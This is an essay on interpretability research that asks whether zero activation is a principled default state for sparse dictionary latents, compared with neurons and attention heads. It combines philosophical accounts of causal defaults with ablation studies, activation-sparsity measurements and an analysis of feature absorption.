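# Zero activation of sparse dictionary latents as a natural default state

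## Sparse dictionaries, ablation baselines and default states

A sparse dictionary represents a neural network's internal activations as a sum of many learned directions, each scaled by a number called a latent. On any one input, nearly all the latents are zero. Researchers use these dictionaries to work out which parts of a language model produce which behaviour, and a common test is to set a latent to zero and see what changes. In doing so, they assume that zero is the latent's neutral state, the value it takes when the thing it detects is absent. Philosophers of causation call such neutral states defaults, and have argued since the 2000s about what makes a state a default and whether the concept is useful.

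### Rewriting an activation as a sum

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes the standard picture of a transformer, the design behind most language models. Each layer has an attention part, made up of several attention heads, which moves information between tokens. It also has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. Each part adds its output to the vector it received, so the vector at any point is a running total of everything that earlier parts added, called the residual stream. An activation is any value or vector that the network computes, and the units in an MLP's hidden layer are its neurons.

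Most neurons respond to many unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret. One suspected reason is superposition. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. A sparse dictionary is an attempt to separate these concepts. It has many more directions than the activation has dimensions, and it is trained to use only a few at a time.

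The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It takes an activation x and writes it as

x = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + ε(x)

Here fᵢ(x) is the value of latent i, which is zero or positive. To compute it, the encoder takes the dot product of x with a separate encoder direction and adds a constant. The result is the pre-activation, which a thresholding step sets to zero if it is too low. The vector dᵢ is the decoder direction, which the latent adds to the sum in proportion to its value. The decoder bias b is the same for every input, and it is the whole reconstruction when every latent is zero. The reconstruction error ε(x) is whatever part of x the other terms leave out, so the equation holds exactly for every dictionary, however poor.

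Training minimizes the sum of the squared error and a penalty that grows with the values of the latents. The researcher picks a constant that sets the weight of the penalty. A latent at zero adds no penalty, while a latent above zero has to reduce the error by enough to outweigh the penalty it adds. Many of the zeros are therefore a result of the penalty that the researcher chose to include.

Dunefsky and colleagues and Ameisen and colleagues both use "feature" for what other researchers call a latent. It helps to separate the two terms. The latent is the number that the encoder computes, and the feature is the property or direction in the network that the latent is supposed to track. If "feature" covers both, then "the feature is zero" and "the feature is absent" sound like the same claim, which obscures the question of whether zero is a natural default.

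A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it takes an MLP's input vector and predicts its output vector, so the left-hand side of the equation becomes MLP(x). A transcoder latent therefore stands in for a piece of the network's computation, whereas an SAE latent describes the network's state. Transcoder latents don't seem to be harder to understand than SAE latents. Dunefsky and colleagues shuffled together 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both for layer 15 of the language model Pythia-410M, and judged each latent without knowing its source. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents.

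Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP output at that layer and every later one, with a separate decoder direction for each. Ameisen and colleagues trained these dictionaries on a small 18-layer model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced all the small model's MLPs with their largest dictionary, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong or on which it was more than 80% confident. This is a high rate of agreement for a replacement, but the error term still matters.

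### How sparse is sparse?

Researchers measure sparsity per token with L0, the average number of latents above zero on a token, or per latent with density, the share of tokens on which a given latent is above zero. L0 is on the order of a hundred in the cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues.

The densities of all the latents sum to L0, so the average density is L0 divided by the size of the dictionary. The dictionaries for the 18-layer model ranged from 300,000 to 10 million latents. With about a hundred latents active per token, the average latent is active on roughly one token in 3,000 in the smallest dictionary and one in 100,000 in the largest.

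Those are averages, and individual latents can differ greatly from them. One latent that Dunefsky and colleagues found in a transcoder for GPT2-small is probably rarely active. The tokens that most directly increase its activation are "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European and mostly Polish surnames, which are uncommon in ordinary English text. At the other extreme, latents active on more than about a tenth of tokens are usually called dense latents.

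### Removing a component means choosing a number

Ablation means removing a component from a network to see what it does. The next layer still requires an input in the component's place, so the researcher has to supply a value, called the baseline. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the component's average over a dataset, and resample ablation uses the component's value on some other input.

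The choice of baseline can matter a great deal. Suppose a component takes the values 1, 2, 6, 7 and 9 on five inputs, and the model's output is 10 plus twice that value. On the fifth input, the output is 28. How much of that is due to the component?

| Intervention on the fifth input | Value put in | Output | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 28 | |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Mean ablation | 5 | 20 | 8 |
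| Resample ablation, first input | 1 | 12 | 16 |
| Resample ablation, fourth input | 7 | 24 | 4 |

The apparent effect of the same component output ranges from 4 to 18, depending on the ablation method. None of these numbers is a mistake, because each method makes a different comparison. Zero ablation compares the component with no output from it, mean ablation compares it with its own average, and resampling compares this input with one particular other input. The component never takes the value 0 or 5 in this dataset, so only resampling gives the later layers a value that the component really produces.

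Averaging the resampled outputs over all five inputs gives 20, the same as mean ablation, but only because the output here is a straight-line function of the value. If the output were instead 0 for values up to 5 and the excess over 5 for larger values, mean ablation would give 0, while the resampled outputs would average 1.4. Real networks are often nonlinear in this way, so the two methods can disagree even when the resampled outputs are averaged over many samples.

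For a latent, all three ablations have the same form. The researcher replaces x with

x′ = x − (fᵢ(x) − v) dᵢ

where v is 0, the latent's mean, or its value on another input. The rest of the activation stays as it was, error included. When v is 0, one whole term drops out of the sum and nothing else moves. It's a very tidy operation, and the tidiness is surely part of the appeal of zero. It also has a blind side: on inputs where the latent is already zero, x′ equals x, and zero ablation cannot find any effect at all.

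### Default and deviant values

Philosophers studying causation met a similar difficulty. Much of the modern work starts from David Lewis's 1973 proposal, which explains causes in terms of counterfactuals. In its simplest form, the spark caused the fire if there would have been no fire without the spark. Later writers, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, expressed this idea with causal models, which are sets of variables with equations that fix the value of each variable from the values of others. To work out what would have happened otherwise, one overwrites a variable with a different value and recalculates the rest. This is the same operation as an ablation, so it also needs a replacement value.

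The equations don't settle which events are causes, even when there are only two values to choose from and the replacement seems obvious. Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock call this the problem of isomorphism in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) and illustrate it with a pair of examples.

In one example, lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to burn it down. The fire doesn't depend on the lightning as things stand, because the match would have started it anyway. But it would depend on the lightning if there were no match, and a widely used definition by Halpern and Pearl counts that as causation. This agrees with how most people would judge the case, since they would call both the lightning and the match causes.

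In the other example, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard who doesn't know this adds an antidote, and the victim survives. Survival needs either no poison or some antidote, just as the fire needed either lightning or a match, so the two examples have the same equations with different variable names. If there had been poison, survival would have depended on the antidote, so the antidote is a cause under the definition. Most people disagree, because there was no poison to neutralise.

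Something other than the equations must separate the cases, and several philosophers proposed that it is the distinction between default and deviant values. Poisoning coffee, for example, deviates from the default of not poisoning it. In *Structural Equations and Causation*, Ned Hall (2007) calls the lack of this distinction the most philosophically interesting problem facing the standard models.

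Accounts of causation can build in normality in more than one way. *Actual Causation* (Fischer, 2021) explains that Peter Menzies tests for a difference starting from the most normal version of the situation rather than the actual one. In the most normal forest there is neither lightning nor a match, and adding either starts a fire. In the most normal coffee there is no poison, so adding antidote changes nothing. Halpern and Hitchcock rank situations by how normal they are and count an imagined situation only if it is at least as normal as the real one, which allows taking away the match but not adding poison.

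Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, had earlier given the fullest account of what a default is. He defines it as the value we would expect a variable to have if we knew of no intervening causes. This is typically a state that persists on its own. Unlike deviant values, defaults usually need no explanation. Hitchcock acknowledges that what counts as the default depends on context. In common-sense terms, being alive is the default, because a person stays alive unless something kills them, but a physiologist who considers how much work it takes to keep a body running might treat death as the default. In Newtonian physics, a moving object's default velocity is whatever velocity it had a moment earlier, so it has no fixed default.

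Hitchcock uses defaults to explain why omissions seem odd as causes. Suppose an assassin poisons the victim's coffee, a bodyguard withholds the antidote, and the victim dies. The death depends on both the poisoning and the bodyguard's inaction. If the poisoning variable returns to its default, so does the victim, who lives. The bodyguard's inaction is already a default, yet the victim dies. The path from the bodyguard to the death therefore needs a deviant value from outside it, the poisoning, to explain the death. Hitchcock calls this parasitic dependence and stays neutral on whether it is real causation.

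The diagnosis rests on a principle, which Hitchcock borrows loosely from Leibniz, that a variable takes its default value when all its causes take theirs. Lewis and other philosophers had long relied on this principle implicitly when they drew neuron diagrams, which represent causal stories with circles for neurons and arrows for the signals between them. Hitchcock notes that these diagrams assume a neuron fires only if another neuron stimulates it, so not firing is its default state. This assumption can fail for neurons in a language model, because each can have a bias, a constant added to its inputs. A neuron with a positive bias can be active even when all its inputs are zero.

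Not everyone accepts defaults. According to Fischer's *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, Blanchard and Schaffer (2017) argue in *Cause without Default* that a better choice of variables resolves the puzzle cases, and that defaults are close to a free parameter that theorists can set to get the result they want. Nappo (2016) argues in *Causal Models and Default* that adding defaults doesn't solve the problem of isomorphism, which was the motive for adding them.

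The free-parameter worry also arises when choosing an ablation baseline. *Cause and Norm* (2009), by Hitchcock and the experimental philosopher Joshua Knobe, describes a family of theories on which one event causes another if the second depends on the first in a "normalized" version of what happened, with abnormal features replaced by more normal ones. An ablation study does something similar with a network, and whoever chooses the baseline also chooses what counts as normal, even if they don't mean to.

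### Four things "default" can mean

"Normal" can mean several things, though. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, include moral obligations, social conventions, prototypes and statistics among its meanings. Some of these, such as moral obligations, don't apply to a latent. Four meanings matter for a latent, and they are easy to confuse.

A default can be the usual value, calculated from the data as either the most common value or the average. A latent that is above zero on one token in a thousand has zero as its most common value, but its average is slightly above zero. The component with values 1, 2, 6, 7 and 9 has an average but no most common value.

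People don't always treat what is usual as the default. Hitchcock and Knobe discuss an experiment about a philosophy department where administrative assistants are allowed to take pens from the receptionist's desk and professors are not, though both regularly do. One day a professor and an assistant each take one, and the pens run out. Participants tended to agree that the professor caused the problem and to disagree that the assistant did. Taking pens was usual for both of them, but only the professor was breaking a rule.

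A default can also be a resting value, the one a variable has when nothing acts on it. This sense is closest to Hitchcock's definition and to a comparison by Tim Maudlin that Fischer recounts: Newton's first law describes how an object moves when nothing acts on it, and the second law describes how forces make it deviate. A resting state need not be common. For example, the inertial path of a thrown ball is a straight line, but no ball thrown across a garden follows it. For a latent, it is unclear what "nothing acts on it" would mean. If the encoder is given a vector of zeros, its constant term determines the latent's value, which is above zero if that constant is high enough. The network is also very unlikely to supply an all-zero vector.

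A latent contributes nothing when its value is zero, because zero times its decoder direction adds nothing to the sum. The same arithmetic applies to methods that use these dictionaries. Dunefsky and colleagues calculate how much one transcoder latent directly contributes to a later one by multiplying the earlier latent's value by a fixed number that depends only on the two latents' directions, so a latent at zero gets a score of zero. The graphs that Ameisen and colleagues draw to explain a model's answer leave out inactive latents, which are nearly all of the latents.

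Finally, a default can be the value that means "absent". A zero then indicates that the feature the latent tracks is not present in the network. Whether this is correct depends on how well the encoder detects the feature, which can't be determined by counting zeros or multiplying by them. Halpern and Hitchcock's account of the normal includes norms of proper functioning, such as the way a heart or a car engine is supposed to work. This is the only kind of norm that seems to apply to a latent, since a latent that is zero while its feature is present fails at what people use it for.

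Four claims about a latent's zero activation are easy to confuse, as they are for a silent smoke detector. A silent detector is in its usual state, stays in that state unless something sets it off, and adds no noise to the room. People conclude from this that there is no smoke. They are usually right, but a detector with a flat battery is silent even when there is smoke.

Researchers can easily move from reading a sparse latent's zero as "feature absent" to treating zero as the natural baseline for ablating the latent, and much interpretability work relies on that step. Does sparsity justify both uses of zero by giving latents a principled default state that neurons and attention heads lack?

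## Why zero looks like a default for sparse latents but not for dense components

The "default" value of a component could mean its usual value, its resting value, the value that adds nothing, or the value that means "absent". For a sparse latent, all four seem to be zero. If they are, researchers who prefer different meanings will still choose the same baseline, which mostly removes the worry that the default is a free parameter. For neurons and attention heads, the four values seem to differ, so any choice of baseline has to be justified.

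### The argument

Written out as premises, the argument goes like this:

1. A sparse latent is zero on nearly every token, so zero is its usual value.
2. The threshold gives zero unless the pre-activation is high enough, so zero is its resting value.
3. A latent at zero adds nothing to the reconstruction.
4. When a latent is at zero, the feature it tracks is absent.
5. No single value of a dense component fits all four descriptions.

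It follows that zero is a principled default for sparse latents and that dense components have no such default.

Two of these premises do little to support the contrast. A latent at zero adds nothing, but the same is true of a neuron, whose output is a number times a fixed vector, and of an attention head, whose output is a vector added to the residual stream. Sparsity alone also can't establish that a zero means "absent". The contrast therefore depends mostly on the usual value and the resting value.

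A sparse latent rests at zero because of its threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1. Pre-activations of −8, −0.3 and 0.9 all become exactly 0, so a wide range of inputs leaves the latent at zero and only a fairly specific input activates it. Zero is therefore about as close as a latent gets to a state in which nothing acts on it. In a dense component, which has no threshold, zero is just a point that the value passes through between −0.1 and 0.1.

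The table compares the usual values of two hypothetical latents, each of which is either 0 or 10, with the usual value of a hypothetical neuron whose values form a bell curve around 0.5.

| Component | Most common value | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent at 10 on 1 token in 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Latent at 10 on 40% of tokens | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4.90 |
| Neuron spread around 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

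If a latent has the value a on a share p of tokens and is zero otherwise, its mean is pa. The mean's distance from zero, as a fraction of the active value, is therefore p, the latent's density. For the rare latent, this distance is 0.1% of the active value, so it hardly matters which kind of average we call "usual". The latent active on 40% of tokens has a mean of 4, a value it never takes, and zero is usual only in the sense that it is the most common value. If that latent's density rose above one half, its most common value would be 10.

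The neuron's mean, median and most common value are all 0.5, and zero is 2.5 standard deviations below that. Setting the neuron to zero removes its contribution but also puts it in a state it almost never reaches. Setting the rare latent to zero removes its contribution and restores its usual state in one step, which is the main reason the argument is attractive.

### What zero does to an attention head

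Attention heads are the clearest example of components with no natural zero. A head's output is a weighted average of vectors computed from the current token and earlier ones. In a standard head the weights are positive and add up to one, so no choice of weights reliably makes the output zero.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why this makes zero ablation misleading. Replacing a component's value can do damage in two ways. It can delete information the model needed, which is the effect researchers want to measure. It can also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The new value then makes the model treat the input as a different input, or as something unlike anything in its training data. If later layers have always received roughly the same vector from a head, removing it may disrupt their computation even when it carried no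 information about the particular sentence.

To separate the two effects, they search for the constant that does the least damage on average and use it as the baseline. No replacement that ignores the input can do better, because any such replacement is either a constant or a random draw from several constants, and random draws can't beat the best constant on average. Any extra damage from another input-independent baseline must therefore come from spoofing.

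They tested this on GPT-2-small with sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, and Mary gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They measured damage as the change in the model's predictions. For the median attention head or MLP block, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as the mean. By this measure, nearly nine-tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation is an artefact of setting it to zero. For mean ablation, the artefact is about two-thirds.

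Setting components to zero also changes which ones look important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with one obtained by swapping in activations from the same sentence with different names, which keeps most of the context intact. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero, 0.83 for the mean and 0.91 for the best constant.

The choice of baseline also matters for circuits, which are small sets of components, or of connections between them, that are supposed to account for a behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits kept an accuracy of 0.14 to 0.68 under mean ablation, while replacing individual connections with zeros brought the larger models close to total collapse. Zeroing the source components instead left the larger models with 35% to 90% accuracy.

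Zeroing dense components doesn't always mislead. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) zeroed circuits of heads and MLP blocks in several language models and found that removing one task's circuit hurt an unrelated task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. They reached the same conclusions with mean ablation. Because their finding compares circuits, it can hold even if zeroing exaggerates every effect by a similar amount, but that exaggeration would distort an estimate of how much a single component matters.

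An independent researcher's experiment from May 2026 shows how badly such a claim can go wrong. The researcher trained an SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, and tested it on 2,000 artificial sequences. In each sequence, a token A is followed by B, then appears again after a short gap, so the model should predict B. This kind of copying is called induction. One latent was much more active on these sequences than on matched controls, and the researcher looked for the attention head in layer 12 that drove it.

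| Ablated head | Change in the latent, zero ablation | Change in the latent, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Head 3 | −57% | +7% |
| Head 6 | −12% | +1% |
| Head 0 | −19% | +4% |
| Head 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Head 3 looks like the source of the latent's activity under zero ablation, but mean-ablating any one head doesn't lower that activity. The researcher had half-written an account of a one-head circuit before trying mean ablation.

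Head 3 may still have an effect. The mean came from the same artificial sequences, so if the head adds a similar signal to all of them, mean ablation may restore part of that signal. Resample ablation would have been a useful third comparison, but the researcher didn't run it. The work also covers only one model and one layer, and has one author. The qualitative result held in three SAEs trained from different random seeds, but the percentages come from a single run. The two baselines can agree, since ablating head 6 reduced a second latent by about 30% under both methods. For head 3, however, the sign of the effect measured at the latent depended on an arbitrary choice of baseline for the head, which it shouldn't.

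### Many neurons do rest at zero

Neurons are a harder case for the argument because some of them have the same threshold as a latent. A ReLU neuron outputs its pre-activation if that is positive and exactly zero otherwise, and many SAE encoders also use ReLU.

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) found that such neurons are above zero 3.0% of the time in T5-Base, a Google language model, and 6.3% of the time in an image model of similar design. T5-Base has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, so about 92 are active on a typical token. That is close to the L0 of about a hundred in Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders, although those dictionaries span a whole model and have far more latents.

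The average is low because most neurons fire rarely, not because a handful are always on and thousands are dead. In T5's first MLP layer, about 93.5% of neurons were active on fewer than a tenth of tokens, a few were active on around half, and every neuron was active at least once. By the standard usually applied to latents, most of these neurons wouldn't count as dense.

A sparse dictionary is trained with a penalty or a hard limit that pushes its latents to zero, but T5 had neither. About half of its neurons were active at the start of training, as expected with random weights, and the share fell as training went on. The same thing happened when Li and colleagues trained image models on random labels and on images made of random pixels. This makes it harder to argue that a neuron's usual zero means "absent", because random pixels contain hardly any meaningful features that could be absent.

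ReLU is less common than it was, but some models still use it. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) wanted to save memory by not storing zeros, so they measured activations in Nemotron-H-8B, which squares the output of each ReLU. They found that 92.73% of the MLP activations were exactly zero, with 91.76% in the least sparse of 256 batches. In a much smaller GPT-style model, the share of zeros rose from about 50% at the start of training to 82%.

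These neurons differ from latents mainly in degree. A neuron active on 3% of tokens, at a roughly constant value, has a mean of about 3% of that value. The gap between zero and the mean is larger than for a latent active on one token in 1,000, but it's still small. Zero is also a normal input for the later layers, which received it often during training.

### Neurons that are close to zero but never there

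Most current language models use activation functions smoother than ReLU. GELU, which GPT-2 uses, resembles ReLU but returns small negative values for negative inputs. An input of −1 gives about −0.16, and −3 gives about −0.004. The output of an inactive GELU neuron is therefore close to zero but not exactly zero.

Gated neurons depart further from ReLU. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) defines the commonest type, SwiGLU, as

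SwiGLU(g, u) = Swish(g) · u

where g and u are two separate readings of the neuron's input, and Swish(g) is g/(1 + e^(−g)). The first reading works as a gate. If g is 3 and u is 2, the neuron's value is about 5.7. If u is −2 instead, the value is about −5.7. When g is −5 the gate is nearly closed, and with u at 2 the value is only about −0.07. According to *Prox* (2026), SwiGLU remains the most widely adopted gated design, and models that use it include Llama-3, Qwen3 and Mistral.

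A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B can take either sign, and the sign can carry meaning. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) describes one with strong positive values on the English pronoun "it" and strong negative values on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Zero is the lowest value a sparse latent can take, but this neuron has meaningful values on both sides of zero.

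Zero is a typical value for gated neurons when their activations are pooled across a layer. Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, plotted the activations of Llama-3-8B and found that values inside the MLP had a mean of about zero and a sharp peak there. Because their plots pool all the neurons in a layer, they don't show whether zero is typical of each neuron. If half of the neurons were centred on 0.5 and half on −0.5, for example, the pooled mean would still be zero, though no neuron had a mean of zero.

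A more direct test is to replace small values with exact zeros and see whether the model still works. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) kept the largest activations for each token and zeroed the rest, to find the highest share they could zero while preserving at least 99% of the model's accuracy. For the values that gated neurons pass on, none of which were exactly zero to begin with, that share was 51.89% in Llama-3.1-8B and 74.12% in Gemma3-27B.

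This doesn't justify zero-ablating a neuron on every input. The procedure zeroes only values that are already small, so it changes each of them only slightly. It amounts to adding a threshold after training, which makes zero the default on inputs where the neuron's value was already close to zero. Zeroing a neuron whose value is −5.7 is a different intervention because it changes the value much more.

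Even for the small values, zero isn't quite the right replacement. In *Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) set the smallest half of the activations entering the linear layers of Llama3-8B to zero. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 6.75 to 8.34. Adding a learned vector, the same for every input, reduced it to 7.83. With 60% of activations set to zero, adding such a vector reduced perplexity from 11.62 to 9.63.

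Each constant compensates for the average of the removed values across inputs, so it would have corrected little if those values had averaged to zero. At 50% removal, it recovered only about a third of the loss, so most of the damage came from small values that differed between inputs. When Xu and colleagues removed just 25%, the constant made this model very slightly worse. Zero therefore seems to be a decent approximation of a gated neuron's quiet state, but a worse one the more neurons it replaces at once.

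Some modern models also have exact zeros on a larger scale. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The Qwen3-30B-A3B model that Szatkowski and colleagues studied uses 8 of its 128 experts per token. The other 120 contribute nothing, so zero is as clear a default for an expert as for any latent, although the neurons inside the 8 chosen experts are ordinary gated ones.

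### Few neurons matter, but few are zero

Arora and colleagues tested the belief that neurons are too tangled to be useful for tracing circuits. Their main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and subject-verb agreement. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". They scored each neuron by its estimated effect on that preference, kept the highest-scoring ones and set the rest to their means. They did the same with SAE latents and other parts of the model, including attention outputs.

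They scored the circuits on faithfulness and completeness. Faithfulness is 1 if the circuit alone restores the full model's preference between the verbs, and 0 if it does no better than ablating everything. Completeness is the same score with the circuit ablated and everything else left alone, so a perfect circuit scores 0. Circuits of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both. That is well under 0.1% of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, even though the count treats the same neuron at two different tokens as two units. Circuits of SAE latents did no better at the same size.

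Part of the improvement over earlier work came from building circuits from the MLP's neurons. Previous comparisons had used the MLP's output vector, which mixes the neurons' values together, and the neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller. The rest of the improvement came from a better method of estimating each neuron's effect. With the older method, latents still had a modest advantage.

This result shows that the circuit is sparse, meaning that few neurons matter for the behaviour. It doesn't show that neuron activations are sparse in the way that latent activations are, with most units at zero. For example, a neuron that has the value 3 on every token is never at zero, but replacing it with its mean changes nothing, so it would never be included in one of these circuits. Similarly, the hundreds of thousands of neurons outside the agreement circuit needn't have been at zero, as long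 as their departures from their means hardly affected the choice of verb.

The same caution applies to a result from Li and Subramani that looks more like latent behaviour. They built a separate neuron circuit for each example of a task and found that, in the median case, only about 4% of a circuit's neurons appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. So individual neurons tend to matter on some inputs and not on others. But a neuron can drop out of a circuit without being near zero, either because its value barely differs between the input and its altered counterpart or because the later layers do not respond to it.

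In an appendix, Arora and colleagues repeated one version of the agreement experiment with zero ablation instead of mean ablation, for both neurons and SAE latents. Neurons still gave the smallest circuits, although one might expect the change to put them at a disadvantage if zero were a natural default for latents but not for neurons.

This is weak evidence against the contrast. A ranking can stay the same while the scores behind it change substantially. Both scores are also measured relative to a model in which everything has been ablated with the same baseline, so some of the damage from zero ablation may cancel out. In this version of the experiment, the method for choosing neurons also estimated their effects relative to zero, which could favour neurons that zero ablation suits. The appendix does rule out the strong claim that zero ablation makes neuron circuits useless.

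### The part of the contrast that survives

The contrast with sparse latents is clearest for attention heads, which have no threshold and don't usually output zero. Zeroing them does a lot of damage unrelated to lost information. The contrast is weaker for gated neurons, whose inactive values are close to zero but not exactly zero, and whose strong activations can be positive or negative.

The contrast with sparse latents mostly fails for ReLU neurons, which also have exact zeros, are usually at zero, and get their zeros from a threshold. A typical latent differs from a typical ReLU neuron in density. The neurons in T5-Base are active on about one token in 33 on average, while the latents in even the smallest of Anthropic's dictionaries for its 18-layer model are active on about one in 3,000. A latent's mean is therefore roughly 90 times closer to zero, relative to its active value, which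 is an advantage for anyone who wants the choice of baseline not to matter.

Zero therefore looks like a default for units that a threshold keeps at zero on most inputs, but not for units that vary continuously. Neurons fall into both groups, and some latents belong in the second. For example, a latent that is active on 40% of tokens has a less natural zero than most neurons in T5.

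## How a latent comes to read zero, and when the feature is there anyway

A latent can be zero on nearly every token and still be an unreliable indicator of whether its feature is present. The encoder produces the zero through a short calculation, and the feature's absence is only one possible cause.

### From pre-activation to zero

The encoder computes a latent's pre-activation, which includes a constant called the encoder bias, and a thresholding rule then determines the latent's activation. ReLU turns negative values into zero, as it does in a neuron. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent during training, and outputs the full pre-activation if it exceeds that threshold and zero otherwise. TopK, as defined in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), has no fixed threshold and instead keeps the k largest values on each token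 and sets the rest to zero.

Take an activation with two numbers, (2, 1), and four latents, each with an encoder bias of −0.5. Every JumpReLU threshold is 1, and TopK keeps one latent.

| Latent | Encoder direction | Pre-activation | ReLU | JumpReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
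| D | (−1, 0) | −2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Latent B is nonzero only under ReLU, and latent A is nonzero under every rule except TopK. Latent D, which points in the opposite direction to A, is zero under all three rules, no matter how negative its pre-activation is.

If the activation is instead (2, −1), latent A's pre-activation is still 1.5, because it depends only on the first number. Latent C's drops to 0.5, which leaves A with the largest pre-activation, so TopK now gives A the value 1.5 instead of 0. A zero under TopK therefore shows only that k other latents had higher pre-activations, not that the latent's own was low.

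During training, a variant called BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, so whether a latent is zero on one token can depend on unrelated text. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) replace this rule after training with a single threshold for all latents, so each zero again depends only on the latent's own pre-activation.

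### Does a latent rest at zero?

If a default is the value a variable takes when nothing acts on it, we can test simply whether zero is a latent's default by giving the encoder an input that carries no information about any particular text and seeing which latents stay at zero.

The decoder bias is a sensible input to try because the dictionary outputs it when no latent is active. If every latent is zero on this input, the dictionary reconstructs it perfectly. An active latent would mean that the encoder detects a feature in an input that the decoder can reconstruct without any.

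The weights alone determine whether a latent is zero when the input equals the decoder bias. In the ReLU design that Gao and colleagues describe, the encoder first subtracts the decoder bias from the activation. At this input only the encoder bias remains, so a latent is zero exactly when its encoder bias is zero or negative. With JumpReLU, the encoder bias only has to be below the latent's threshold. Gao and colleagues' TopK design has no encoder bias, so every latent is zero at this input. But even a slight departure from the decoder bias will usually make k latents active, because TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations however small they are.

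The average activation over a dataset is another reasonable input and a harder test. Apart from reconstruction error, it equals the decoder bias plus the sum of each latent's mean value times its decoder direction. A rare latent with a mean of 0.01 adds almost nothing to that average, so it will probably stay at zero. A latent active on 40% of tokens, with a mean of 4, could easily be zero on the decoder bias but active on the average activation. Zero may therefore be such a latent's value when nothing is happening, but not when nothing unusual is happening.

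The test is very easy to run, but *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) doesn't include it among its eight measures for comparing SAEs. Passing it would show that a latent reads zero when its feature is absent, but the latent could still read zero when the feature is present.

### The latent that misses "short"

To identify a false zero, researchers need a way other than the latent to tell that the feature is present. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used the first letter of a word as the feature, which is easy to check and which Gemma-2-2B can usually name when prompted with a few examples. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in the activations that best picks out words starting with that letter.

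They then looked for latents that did the same job in SAEs published by Google DeepMind. Precision is the share of a latent's activations on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent is active. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Latent 6510, in a layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents, seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81.

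Latent 6510 is at zero on the word "short", although the probe still detects the S and the model can still name the letter. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", is active instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it is about five times as active as latent 6510 normally would be, so it adds roughly as much of the S direction.

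Chanin and colleagues measured how far the model's score for the right letter exceeded its average score for the other letters. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. After they removed the S component from latent 1085's direction, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. So the S feature was present and the model was using it, but the "short" latent had absorbed it.

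Someone who relied on latent 6510 would conclude that the model hadn't represented the S in "short". Setting the latent to zero would appear to confirm this, because the latent is already zero and the model's output wouldn't change.

### Why the penalty rewards absorption

Absorption is often the best solution for the SAE's training objective, so it can occur even when training succeeds.

Suppose "starts with S" has a direction s and "short" has a direction t, at right angles to each other and both of length one. Whenever t is present, s is too. Let the "short" latent take over a share δ of the S direction, so that it writes t + δs, and let the S latent read along s − δt. On the word "short", the activation is s + t, which gives

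S latent = 1 − δ

"short" latent = 1

reconstruction = (1 − δ)s + (t + δs) = s + t

The reconstruction is perfect whatever δ is. But the two latents' values add up to 2 − δ, so the sparsity penalty is lowest when δ is 1 and the S latent is exactly zero. On other S words, t is absent and the S latent still has the value 1.

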